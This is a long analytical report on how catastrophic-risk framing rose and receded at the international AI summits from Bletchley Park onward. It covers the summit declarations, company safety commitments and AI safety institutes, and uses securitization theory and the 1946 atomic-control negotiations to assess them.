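# Catastrophic-risk framing at the AI summits, from Bletchley in 2023 to Paris in 2025

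## The summits, their declarations and the idea of framing

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, technology companies, researchers and civil-society groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The British government convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The joint statement at Paris, fifteen months after Bletchley, no longer included that language, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. It is hard to tell from this change whether governments had stopped seeing AI as a possible catastrophe, partly because of how the summits work.

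| Date | Host | Official title | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
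| February 2026; leaders met on the 19th | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | None yet |

Sources differ on the dates of the New Delhi summit. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 16 to 21 February, while the Indian government page Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 18 and 19 February. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the 2028 summit, after Geneva in 2027, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

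### How a summit and its declaration come about

The host picks the title and the agenda. The British government published five objectives for Bletchley on 4 September 2023, two months before the summit, and its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) summarises the discussions under those headings. Four concerned the risks of the most advanced models, or cooperation and research to make AI safer. Only the last, on showing how safe development would let people use AI for good, focused mainly on benefits. The agenda widened at Seoul, where Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, announced in his opening speech that the summit would take in innovation and inclusivity. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the passage. For Geneva, the Swiss cabinet chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" at a meeting on 12 August 2026, according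 to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It also chose two priorities, prosperity for all and trustworthy use, and promised that sponsors' money would not influence the agenda.

The choice of the next host is less formal. South Korea and France emerged as hosts during the Bletchley summit itself. Switzerland made its plans public in June 2025, secured the funding and prepared its bid in close contact with India, but the Swiss government left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, where President Guy Parmelin announced it. Before Paris, the research centre GovAI suggested in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that participants could discuss a more transparent way to choose hosts. GovAI also proposed a clear scope for the series, the trust and safety of advanced AI, because no other international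 forum dealt exclusively with it. It acknowledged that its advice to prefer hosts that are home to leading AI companies would exclude most of the world.

Under this arrangement, a new summit title may reflect a new host's interests as easily as a change of mind among the governments that attend.

A summit declaration is a non-binding text that officials negotiate in advance and governments endorse at the end of the summit (the Paris one is called a "statement"). The EU's Council secretariat circulated drafts of two of these texts to member states. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went out three days before the Paris summit opened, with "XX" in place of the number of participating countries. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a "revised" draft for New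 Delhi, went out nine days before leaders met, with the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries. The final declaration on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has the same wording apart from that list and small corrections of spelling, grammar and punctuation, so leaders did not rewrite the text in New Delhi.

A declaration is therefore good evidence of what many governments could accept, but not of what any one of them believes. Omissions are even harder to interpret. A phrase may be missing because one government insisted on removing it, or because the host never included it in the first draft.

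None of these texts creates legal duties. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve", and five times they soften a statement with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The declaration sets no penalty for inaction, and the only future date it mentions is for another meeting in 2024. The participants in New Delhi were blunter and called that summit's guidelines and principles "voluntary and non-binding". The summits also leave out military AI. A footnote to the Paris draft limits the statement to civil applications, which the drafters describe as in line with previous summits.

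The number of signatories is a poor measure of support because the lists stay open after a summit and a single summit can produce several texts for different groups. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year late, and the New Delhi total went from 89 countries and the EU in Global Government Forum's report to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund in the ministry's list. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, records that ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, and that 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day. The leaders' declaration had fewer signatories than Bletchley's 28 because the leaders' meeting was smaller. The same ten countries and the EU had already formed a smaller group at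 Bletchley, where they joined a separate text on model testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

Companies made their promises separately from the declarations. At Bletchley, AI developers agreed to support independent testing of their next models. At Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, went further in a document of their own, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. They undertook to publish, by the time of the summit in France, a safety framework on severe risks, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. These commitments are voluntary, and in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) the leaders only "note" them. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025,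 twelve companies had published such safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

### Frontier AI and AI safety institutes

In the Bletchley and Seoul documents, "frontier AI" means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, unlike a system that only reads X-rays. The frontier moves, so a model that belonged to it in 2023 may be well behind it three years later, even though its abilities and any dangers that come with them have not changed.

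The definition varied slightly between texts. At Bletchley, governments also included narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm and matched those of the leading models. A program that only designs proteins might qualify. The companies at Seoul limited their promises to general-purpose models.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The British government announced the first at Bletchley and gave it a wide remit, from bias and misinformation to the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. Six months later, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders described public or government-backed institutions that carry out safety research, test models or develop guidance, and stated an ambition to link them in a network. An institute in this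 sense is not a regulator. The leaders at Seoul did not mention any power to license a model or keep it off the market, and the British institute's access to unreleased models rested on voluntary commitments by companies. Some participants at Bletchley suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before deployment, and the British chair listed this among more ambitious policies for future sessions.

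### What framing is and where to look for it

Framing an issue means choosing how to describe the problem, what is at stake and what kind of response fits it. Suppose two officials learn that a new AI model gives expert-level advice on virology. One sees a risk of misuse, with lives at stake, and wants the model tested before release. The other sees a way to speed up drug research, with public health and a national industry at stake, and wants hospitals and start-ups to have access by the summer. They agree about what the model can do, but they frame it differently and will budget for different things as a result.

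Two framings dominate the record of the summits. Catastrophic-risk framing presents advanced AI chiefly as a possible source of very large-scale harm that states share an interest in preventing. Opportunity framing presents AI chiefly as a source of growth, public benefit or national advantage that could be lost through caution. Hardly any summit text uses only one framing. The Bletchley Declaration, the high point of catastrophic-risk language, opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI. In a speech six days before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, argued that the world must address the risks of AI to seize its benefits. A text's framing therefore depends on whether danger or benefit organises the rest of it. Both framings are broader than securitization, the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as an existential threat that justifies exceptional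 measures.

A framing can appear in five places: the summit's title and agenda, the wording of the declaration, leaders' speeches, the commitments governments and companies make, and the mandates of institutions.

The host has almost complete control over the title and agenda, which are the easiest to see. At Bletchley the participants wrote of "future international AI Safety Summits", yet no host since has put the word "safety" in the title. The declaration's wording is stronger evidence of agreement, but it has the drawbacks of any negotiated text. A leader giving a speech speaks for one government and needs nobody else's consent, so a speech can be much sharper than a declaration, as US Vice-President JD Vance's was at Paris. A speech may also be meant more for an audience at home than as a statement of policy from the ministry that handles AI.

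Commitments and mandates are treated here as part of framing because a framing includes a view of the right response, and a pledge or testing programme puts that view into practice. Commitments can also outlast the summit that produced them. At Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks on severe risks by the Paris summit, which had a different host and title. A mandate, meaning the tasks a government assigns to a body such as an AI safety institute, usually changes more slowly than what is said in speeches. When it does change, staff start testing for some dangers and stop testing for others.

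These five can change independently. In a hypothetical example, a country called Norland hosts an "AI Danger Summit". The declaration warns that AI could help someone make a deadly pathogen, and Norland's prime minister devotes her speech to the same fear. Eight companies promise to test their models for this ability, and Norland sets up an institute with forty staff to check the results. Two years later, its neighbour Sudland hosts the "AI Prosperity Summit". The new declaration doesn't mention pathogens, and Sudland's president talks about jobs. By then, fourteen companies have made the testing promise, and Norland's institute has ninety staff, who still run the pathogen tests and have added tests for hacking.

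The claim that catastrophic-risk framing retreated is incomplete unless it specifies where. The framing retreated in the titles, declarations and speeches, but advanced in the pledges and at the institute. The opposite can also happen, since a government may keep signing grave declarations while its institute loses the people who do the testing.

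## Securitization, macrosecuritization and the politics of risk

Governments can agree that something is dangerous and still deal with it through the usual laws, budgets and committees. Scholars of international relations use the idea of securitization to explain why governments handle some dangers outside these routines, and have applied it to war, migration, terrorism, disease and climate change. Applying it to the summits is a stricter test than counting alarming words, because the analyst also has to find out who accepted the warning and what they did about it.

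### What securitization involves

Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, developed the idea of securitization in the late 1980s. The best-known version appears in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde published in 1998. In their account, a securitizing actor, often a political leader, argues that something threatens the existence of a referent object, which is whatever the actor says must survive, such as a state, a national culture or humanity. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take exceptional measures that the audience would not otherwise tolerate.

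Suppose the prime minister of Norland, the invented country from the previous section, tells parliament that terrorists are about to use an AI model to shut down the power grid in midwinter, and that the country would not survive. She asks for the power to seize data centres without a court order. She is the securitizing actor, Norland is the referent object and parliament is the audience. If parliament dismisses the warning, she has made only a securitizing move, the term for such an attempt. If parliament believes her and grants the power, she has securitized the issue.

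Wæver based securitization theory on the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that some sentences perform an action instead of describing one. Saying "I promise", for example, makes a promise. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, explains how Wæver applied this to politics: a state representative who invokes "security" claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. Analysts study the effect of the claim and leave aside whether it is true, so the theory cannot settle whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

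Stritzel takes from the 1998 book three conditions that affect whether a security claim succeeds. The speaker has to follow the conventions of security talk, with its urgency and appeal to survival. The speaker also needs enough authority for the audience to listen. The third condition is the alleged threat itself, which may have features that help or hinder the claim. A general who can point to an army massing at the border has an easier task than a scientist who warns about abilities that no AI model has yet shown.

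*'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, describes the audience as one of the least developed concepts in the original theory. A leader usually faces several audiences at once, among them voters, other politicians, officials and scientists, and they may disagree. In the review's example, Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to win over the British public on invading Iraq in 2003 but secured Parliament's formal agreement, which was enough for him to act. Stritzel argues that acceptance implies voluntary agreement, so its meaning is unclear when the speaker is a dictator. Both problems matter at an international summit, where diplomats accept a text on behalf of populations that may never have heard of it.

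### Whether acceptance is enough

Scholars also disagree about when a securitizing move has succeeded, and the 1998 book supports both sides. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, compares two of its passages. In one, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde include emergency action and rule-breaking among the components of a securitization. In the other, a page earlier, they say that nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, as long as the argument gains enough support to make one legitimate. Floyd reconciles the passages by distinguishing two stages. An issue is securitized once the relevant audience accepts the threat, but the securitization is "successful", in the book's special sense, only when extraordinary measures follow, whether or not they work.

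The requirement of extraordinary measures fits poorly with the evidence. Floyd lists studies of migration, environmental security, HIV/AIDS and European border control that found leaders talking about security but no exceptional policies. Democratic governments rarely suspend the law, even in an emergency. They are more likely to pass new laws, take on new emergency powers or use existing security services to address an unfamiliar problem. Floyd counts these measures as exceptional. Anything a government can do under its existing, non-emergency laws counts as ordinary.

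Mark Salter proposed treating new executive powers as the sign that securitization has succeeded. Floyd rejects this because a government might have wanted those powers anyway. Under her test, securitization succeeds when someone with the power to act identifies a threat, and that person, or someone under their orders, then changes their behaviour and justifies the change by referring to the threat. The change can be quite ordinary. Floyd also drops the requirements that an audience approve and that the threat be existential, arguing that scholars should not impose their own idea of security on the people who practise it.

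Her test is easier to apply to real policies, but it is too broad. Under it, a government that hired ten people to test AI models and cited the danger of misuse would have securitized AI. Wæver similarly objected to another scholar's attempt to include routine measures, asking how an analyst with no definite form to look for would know that something was security at all. The older definition is too narrow, because an analyst who looks only for emergency powers will miss the slower ways a warning changes what a ministry does.

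The choice of test affects how one reads the Bletchley Declaration and the AI safety institute that Britain announced at the same summit. Someone who thinks acceptance is enough would ask whether the declaration's signatories had accepted that there was an existential threat. Someone applying Floyd's test would look at the institute and the reasons ministers gave for it. On the strictest reading, neither acceptance nor new measures are sufficient without some break with normal rules. It is therefore safer to record acceptance and measures separately than to call both "securitization".

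### When humanity is the referent object

Most securitization concerns states or other groups that see each other as threats. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, called this the middle level of world politics and asked what happens above it. A macrosecuritization is a securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilization or humanity, and it can organise smaller conflicts beneath it. During the Cold War, for instance, governments could present a local civil war as part of a worldwide struggle between communism and the West.

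Claims on behalf of all humanity are rarer and have been less successful. Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, quotes Buzan and Wæver's observation that fears of nuclear annihilation and environmental damage had produced such claims, but that these could seldom compete with claims about states. This is partly because they lack a suitable audience. Norland's prime minister can ask her parliament for emergency powers, but anyone who wants exceptional measures on behalf of humanity has to persuade national governments, whose main job is to protect their own citizens.

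Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, centred his work on this difficulty. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) argued that security policy should aim at the survival of humankind, and that treating a danger to everyone as a national security matter could make it worse. According to the obituary *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, he presented a conference paper on 15 March 2023 on why states fail to securitize such dangers. His explanation concerned the great powers, which are both the most important speakers and audience in these cases.

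Sears compared ten cases, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. In his account, people can usually claim both that a dangerous technology endangers humanity, so all states should restrain themselves together, and that a rival may get ahead, so the nation has to be strong. Governments cannot easily act on both claims, because restraint that would protect everyone leaves a country exposed if its rival cheats. Unless the great powers agree that the danger to humanity comes first, Sears argued, they tend to act on the national claim. He did not think this was inevitable, and he counted the ozone hole and biological weapons among the partial successes.

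Sears's definition of failure affects this result. He counts a macrosecuritization as failed when a credible speaker warns of an existential threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. This is a stricter test than any in the 1998 book. Every government could accept the warning and adopt drastic measures, and the attempt would still fail if those measures were too weak.

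### The attempt to control atomic energy in 1946

Sears's first case is also the clearest. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to look for a way to eliminate atomic weapons, which only the United States then had. In March, a committee reporting to Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, produced a plan known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025), the committee wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to take control of all the technologies used to make nuclear weapons. This would prevent governments from turning power programmes into bomb programmes while still letting people benefit from nuclear energy.

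According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee wanted the authority to be at the forefront of nuclear research as well as carry out inspections, because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. The plan relied more on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union than on quick punishment.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the commission on 14 June. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) quotes his opening, in which he told delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead. If they failed, he said, they would condemn everyone to live in fear. This was an almost pure macrosecuritizing move. Baruch named humanity as the referent object and the bomb as the threat, and he proposed a measure that was highly exceptional for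 peacetime, taking the most powerful technology of the age out of national control.

Baruch had also made the plan tougher. He wanted to stop countries from using their veto in the UN Security Council to block punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by defending the veto and proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, all of which were American. His proposal left the details of control for later.

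*The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, a law-review article from the period, gives the Soviet reasons. Soviet leaders saw the exclusion of foreign observers as one of their most important defences and valued the veto because the majority in the Security Council was usually hostile to them. Both sides therefore judged a plan for humanity by how it would affect their own security. The Americans would not disarm without inspections, which the Soviets would not allow while the Americans had the bomb. A study that the US Congress published in 1972 described the plan as an early and serious attempt that failed and was followed by the nuclear arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

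The episode fits Sears's account well, since the plan could fail without anyone denying that the bomb was dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the national framing caused the failure, because distrust between Washington and Moscow could have produced both the framing and the deadlock. Baruch's terms may also have mattered. The law-review article notes that Gromyko was ready to discuss the veto within five days, but apparently not the substance of the American proposals, which suggests that the veto clause gave him something easy to object to. Removing the clause would still have left the problem of inspectors.

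Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the years 1944 to 1951, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), finds that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support, which counts against the idea that states never take such proposals seriously. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, use the same negotiations to offer a different explanation of the failure. They argue that the system of sovereign states depends on the assumption that human history will go on indefinitely. A warning that it might end calls that system into question, so officials come to treat the threat as something the world can live with permanently. On this view, better relations between the great powers would not be enough to overcome this. Uchaev and Kvartalnov also hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded, whereas Sears gave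 some credit to the effort to stop their spread. They disagree partly about how much has to change before an attempt counts as a success.

### Who speaks for humanity

Sears wanted more leaders to speak for humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023) worried about the consequences of this in *Existential security*, a response to his article of the same name. Writing in August 2023, they mentioned that Rishi Sunak had recently met AI industry leaders to discuss existential risks.

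Hobson and Corry object first to the word "humanity", which, like "civilization", has often been used to exclude others or to justify violence against them. Speaking of a single humanity can also hide the fact that some people create extreme risks and others suffer most from them. In a world of unequal states, they argue, the most powerful are likely to decide what humanity needs and how to protect it, and may present their own interests as everyone's. This could create a global security elite that extends existing international hierarchies. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" as a sign that this thinking can lead to global surveillance and preventive policing.

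Hobson and Corry describe a danger without showing that it has happened in a particular case. Still, the negotiations of 1946 give their argument some support. The Soviet government did not believe that an authority acting for humanity would be neutral, and it expected a hostile majority to control any punishments, a suspicion that was self-serving but not absurd.

Sears died in March 2023, so he could not reply. Writers who share his aims have come closest to answering for him. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that states will make the survival of humanity a priority only if they present it as being in their own national interest. This makes the idea more practical, but it also leaves states in charge of defining what humanity needs, which is what Hobson and Corry feared. In his paper on nuclear deterrence, Lewis-Jones concedes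 that a mistaken global measure would do global harm, but he still suggests that creating a world government with a monopoly on nuclear force might be morally required.

Floyd's later work on the ethics of securitization offers a better defence because it sets limits. In the passages that Lewis-Jones quotes, she argues that only a real existential threat can justify securitization, and that a powerful government's claim that one exists is not enough. In *When is securitization morally required*, she adds that governments have a duty to securitize only after less harmful options have demonstrably failed. These conditions would rule out some abuses, but they do not settle who gets to judge whether the threat is real, which is the main point in dispute with advanced AI.

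### Threats and risks

In a 2012 article on climate politics, Olaf Corry had already suggested that some of the policies scholars described as securitization follow a different logic, which he called riskification. To riskify an issue is to treat it as a possible harm to be governed by precaution and long-term management, without an enemy or an emergency. In the definition that Floyd quotes, a risk is a condition that makes harm possible, and the response is a programme of permanent changes that make the referent object less vulnerable and better able to govern itself.

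| | Securitization | Riskification |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | Direct: an enemy or event that will do the damage | Indirect: conditions that make damage possible |
| Time horizon | Short: the threat is close and delay may be fatal | Long: the harm may be distant, uncertain or never happen |
| Type of measure | Exceptional action to stop the threat | Lasting programmes to reduce vulnerability and improve governance |

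If Norland's government believes that a particular group will use AI to make a deadly pathogen and release it next week, it might close the borders and raid laboratories without warrants. The threat is specific, so the measures could end when the police catch the group. If the government believes instead that better models will gradually make such attacks easier, it might test each new model, screen orders for synthetic DNA and build up vaccine production. These measures would have no obvious end date, because there is nobody to arrest.

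The scale of the harm is the same in both cases. A government can therefore speak sincerely of catastrophe and still choose patient, technical measures, so the word "catastrophic" in a summit declaration does not by itself show that governments had securitized AI.

Floyd objects that the distinction depends too much on the analyst. Officials who run a long-term testing programme may regard it as security policy, and she sees no good reason to overrule them just because the programme is undramatic. This is a fair objection to treating the two categories as strictly separate. It matters less when the purpose is to describe a policy, since an analyst can check the cause, the time horizon and the type of measure against documents.

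Riskification is not always milder than securitization. An emergency ends, at least in principle, but an almost unlimited number of conditions could allow some future harm. Hobson and Corry warn that when governments apply the urgency of security to distant and uncertain risks, they treat more and more of life as needing protection. For example, a permanent system for monitoring everyone who trains an AI model could restrict people's freedom more than a brief ban on one model.

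### Five questions for the summits

E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, suggests asking whose security is at issue, what the threat is and who provides the protection. Analysing the summits requires a slightly longer list of questions, because acceptance of a threat and action against it may not occur together there.

1. What is threatened? A speaker may name humanity, a nation, a group of vulnerable people or an industry. The answer separates a macrosecuritizing move from an appeal to national security, and it can differ between a declaration and a speech at the same summit.

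2. By what? Possible answers include a hostile state, criminals who misuse a model, a system that escapes human control, and even the caution of regulators. It matters whether the speaker describes a direct and imminent cause or conditions that might lead to harm later. If the speaker claims that the referent object may not survive, there is a securitizing move.

3. Who accepts it? The words a government signed may describe a serious harm without calling it existential. Parliaments, companies and the public are separate audiences, and the one that matters most is the one whose agreement allows somebody to act.

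4. What measures follow? Promises, budgets, laws and the work of AI safety institutes all count as evidence. Following Floyd, the analyst should also check that the people responsible justified the measure by the threat, since they might have wanted it for other reasons.

5. Are the measures outside normal politics? An order to halt the training of a model under emergency powers would be. A voluntary agreement to let a government laboratory test a model, or a research budget that passed in the usual way, would not. If every measure turns out to be ordinary, then on the strict definition governments never securitized AI, and a later change of tone cannot be desecuritization, the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary bargaining.

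## Catastrophic harm as a shared concern at Bletchley

On 24 May 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by the four, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The executives also talked about voluntary safety measures and agreed to work with a new British AI model taskforce that had £100 million in start-up funding. All four expected AI to improve life dramatically.

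### From a one-sentence warning to a prime minister's speech

Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of the same three companies, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign.

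The statement was short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion. A single sentence was also easier to agree with, because signatories did not have to say how AI might cause extinction, how likely this was or what governments should do about it.

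The statement was a securitizing move on behalf of humanity, since the signatories claimed that humanity might not survive. They asked only for a "global priority", which could mean an emergency treaty or a larger research budget. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted the same level of effort that had gone into reducing nuclear risks, but the response he described consisted of guardrails and institutions that governments should set up early. He compared the situation with the years before Covid-19, when the public paid no attention to pandemics.

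Sunak spoke about AI at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, six days before the summit. The British chair's summary later said this speech had "framed the Summit discussion". Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began with more familiar dangers. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and criminals could use it for fraud, cyber-attacks and child sexual abuse. Humanity might lose control of AI completely, he said, but only "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He then read out the full sentence warning of extinction and immediately told his listeners that they did not need to lose sleep over it, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

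He justified acting anyway as a precaution, because the consequences would be so serious that even an unlikely risk deserved attention, and because the companies building the technology were themselves giving the warning. He did not name an enemy or set a deadline.

Sunak's proposals were correspondingly moderate. He said companies should not be "marking their own homework", so the government would create an AI Safety Institute to test their models. Governments did not yet share an understanding of the risks, so he would seek a first international statement on them at Bletchley. He would also seek an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports on the state of climate science. He ruled out a rush to regulate, partly on principle and partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand.

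The last third of the speech was about benefits, including a supercomputer, cancer vaccines and faster paperwork. Sunak also expected a country that led the world in safe AI to attract jobs and investment. A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) again promised to seize the opportunities of AI and to give people peace of mind.

### The declaration, clause by clause

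Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit. Its 28 national signatories came from every inhabited continent and included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia signed. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank, counts nine participants that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, groups in which richer countries had already been discussing AI. The nine included China, Ukraine, Rwanda and the Philippines.

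The UK government's published text of the Bletchley Declaration discusses opportunities in its first two paragraphs and first mentions risks in the third. The signatories hope that AI will improve health, education, food security and clean energy, and they note that people already encounter it in housing, employment, transport and the courts.

The Bletchley Declaration first mentions risks in the parts of daily life where AI is already used. It lists human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the matters that need attention, and adds the risk of manipulated or deceptive content. It calls all these issues "critically important" and affirms "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

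In the fourth paragraph, the signatories identify "particular safety risks" from frontier AI. These include intentional misuse, as when a criminal gets a model to help plan a cyber-attack, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means that a system does what people want. If a company tells an AI system to cut its electricity bill and the system switches off the fire alarms, nobody has misused it, but it has not done what the company intended. The signatories attribute both problems partly to the fact that nobody fully understands or can easily predict what the models can do.

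They then name cybersecurity and biotechnology as the fields that worry them most, and disinformation as a risk that frontier systems may amplify. The document's best-known sentence follows: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This harm would come from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The word "catastrophic" occurs nowhere else in the document, and "extinction", "existential" and "humanity" do not occur at all.

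The next sentence is just as important, although few people quote it. In it, the signatories call it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of the actions that might address them. They had described bias and privacy as problems to address urgently, but the urgent task for catastrophic harm was to understand it. Starting there was reasonable given how little governments knew in 2023, but it shows that the signatories were not treating catastrophic harm as an emergency.

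The fifth paragraph limits the response further. The signatories recognise that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation that maximises benefits and takes account of risks. Each country may classify risks by its own circumstances and laws. On frontier AI, the signatories resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", again putting understanding before action. The paragraph would not stop a country from passing a strict law, but a government that preferred to pass none could also cite it.

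The declaration's signatories assign a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of unusually powerful systems. They encourage, but do not require, these developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They also welcome policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, but do not commit to providing any help themselves.

### What the governments undertook to do

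Most of the governments' own commitments were about research. They agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build a scientific understanding of them, and support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They also agreed to develop policies at home, including tools for safety testing, while accepting that national approaches might differ, and to meet again in 2024.

The chair's summary that the UK government published on 2 November records one concrete product, a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. All the countries present welcomed the report, and Britain asked Bengio to chair the group writing it, with an advisory panel from participating countries. This gave Sunak something like the scientific panel he wanted. Bengio, one of the best-known signatories of the extinction statement, now had the job of working out what scientists could agree on.

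The plans for testing went furthest, but they came only from a smaller group of ten countries and the EU that met on the second day. According to the UK government's text, members planned to have outsiders test frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They would share results with other countries where a company planned to release the model, if they could do so securely. Ten companies took part, including Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement.

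Participants also raised stricter measures but left them for later summits. Several thought that governments would eventually have to turn voluntary commitments into law. Some suggested testing models early in their training, and participants also discussed an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. They disagreed about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because openness helps researchers but may also help people with bad intentions. If governments had adopted even one or two of these proposals at Bletchley, the summit would look much more like a response to an emergency.

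### Disagreement about which harms mattered

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and several large trade union confederations. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces their main complaints. They called the summit a "closed door event" that concentrated on speculation about remote existential risks, while people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm or being treated unfairly when they applied for loans. They also distrusted the warnings because they came from companies that built frontier systems and were now helping to shape the rules.

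Sunak took the companies' warnings as a reason to act, because businesses do not usually describe their products as dangerous. His critics suspected that the warnings served the companies' interests, and some observers feared that new regulation would keep smaller competitors out of the market. This suspicion has some merit, but it cannot fully explain the extinction statement. Many of the signatories were academics, and a computer scientist such as Stuart Russell, who had spent the weeks before the summit warning of extinction, was not selling a frontier model. Meta's absence from the signatories also suggests that not all the companies saw an advantage in the warning.

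The complaint about exclusion is harder to answer. About 150 people attended the summit, including some from civil society, but Frank reports that most of the civil-society organisations in London for the occasion met separately at the British Library because they had not been invited.

US Vice-President Kamala Harris made the same criticism more diplomatically on the first day of the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) told an audience at the US embassy in London that cyber-attacks and AI-designed bioweapons could "endanger the very existence of humanity". She stated the threat to survival more plainly than Sunak had, and did not add that it was unlikely. She then asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. She asked the same about a woman whose partner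 threatened her with explicit deepfakes, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy in which people could not tell fact from fiction.

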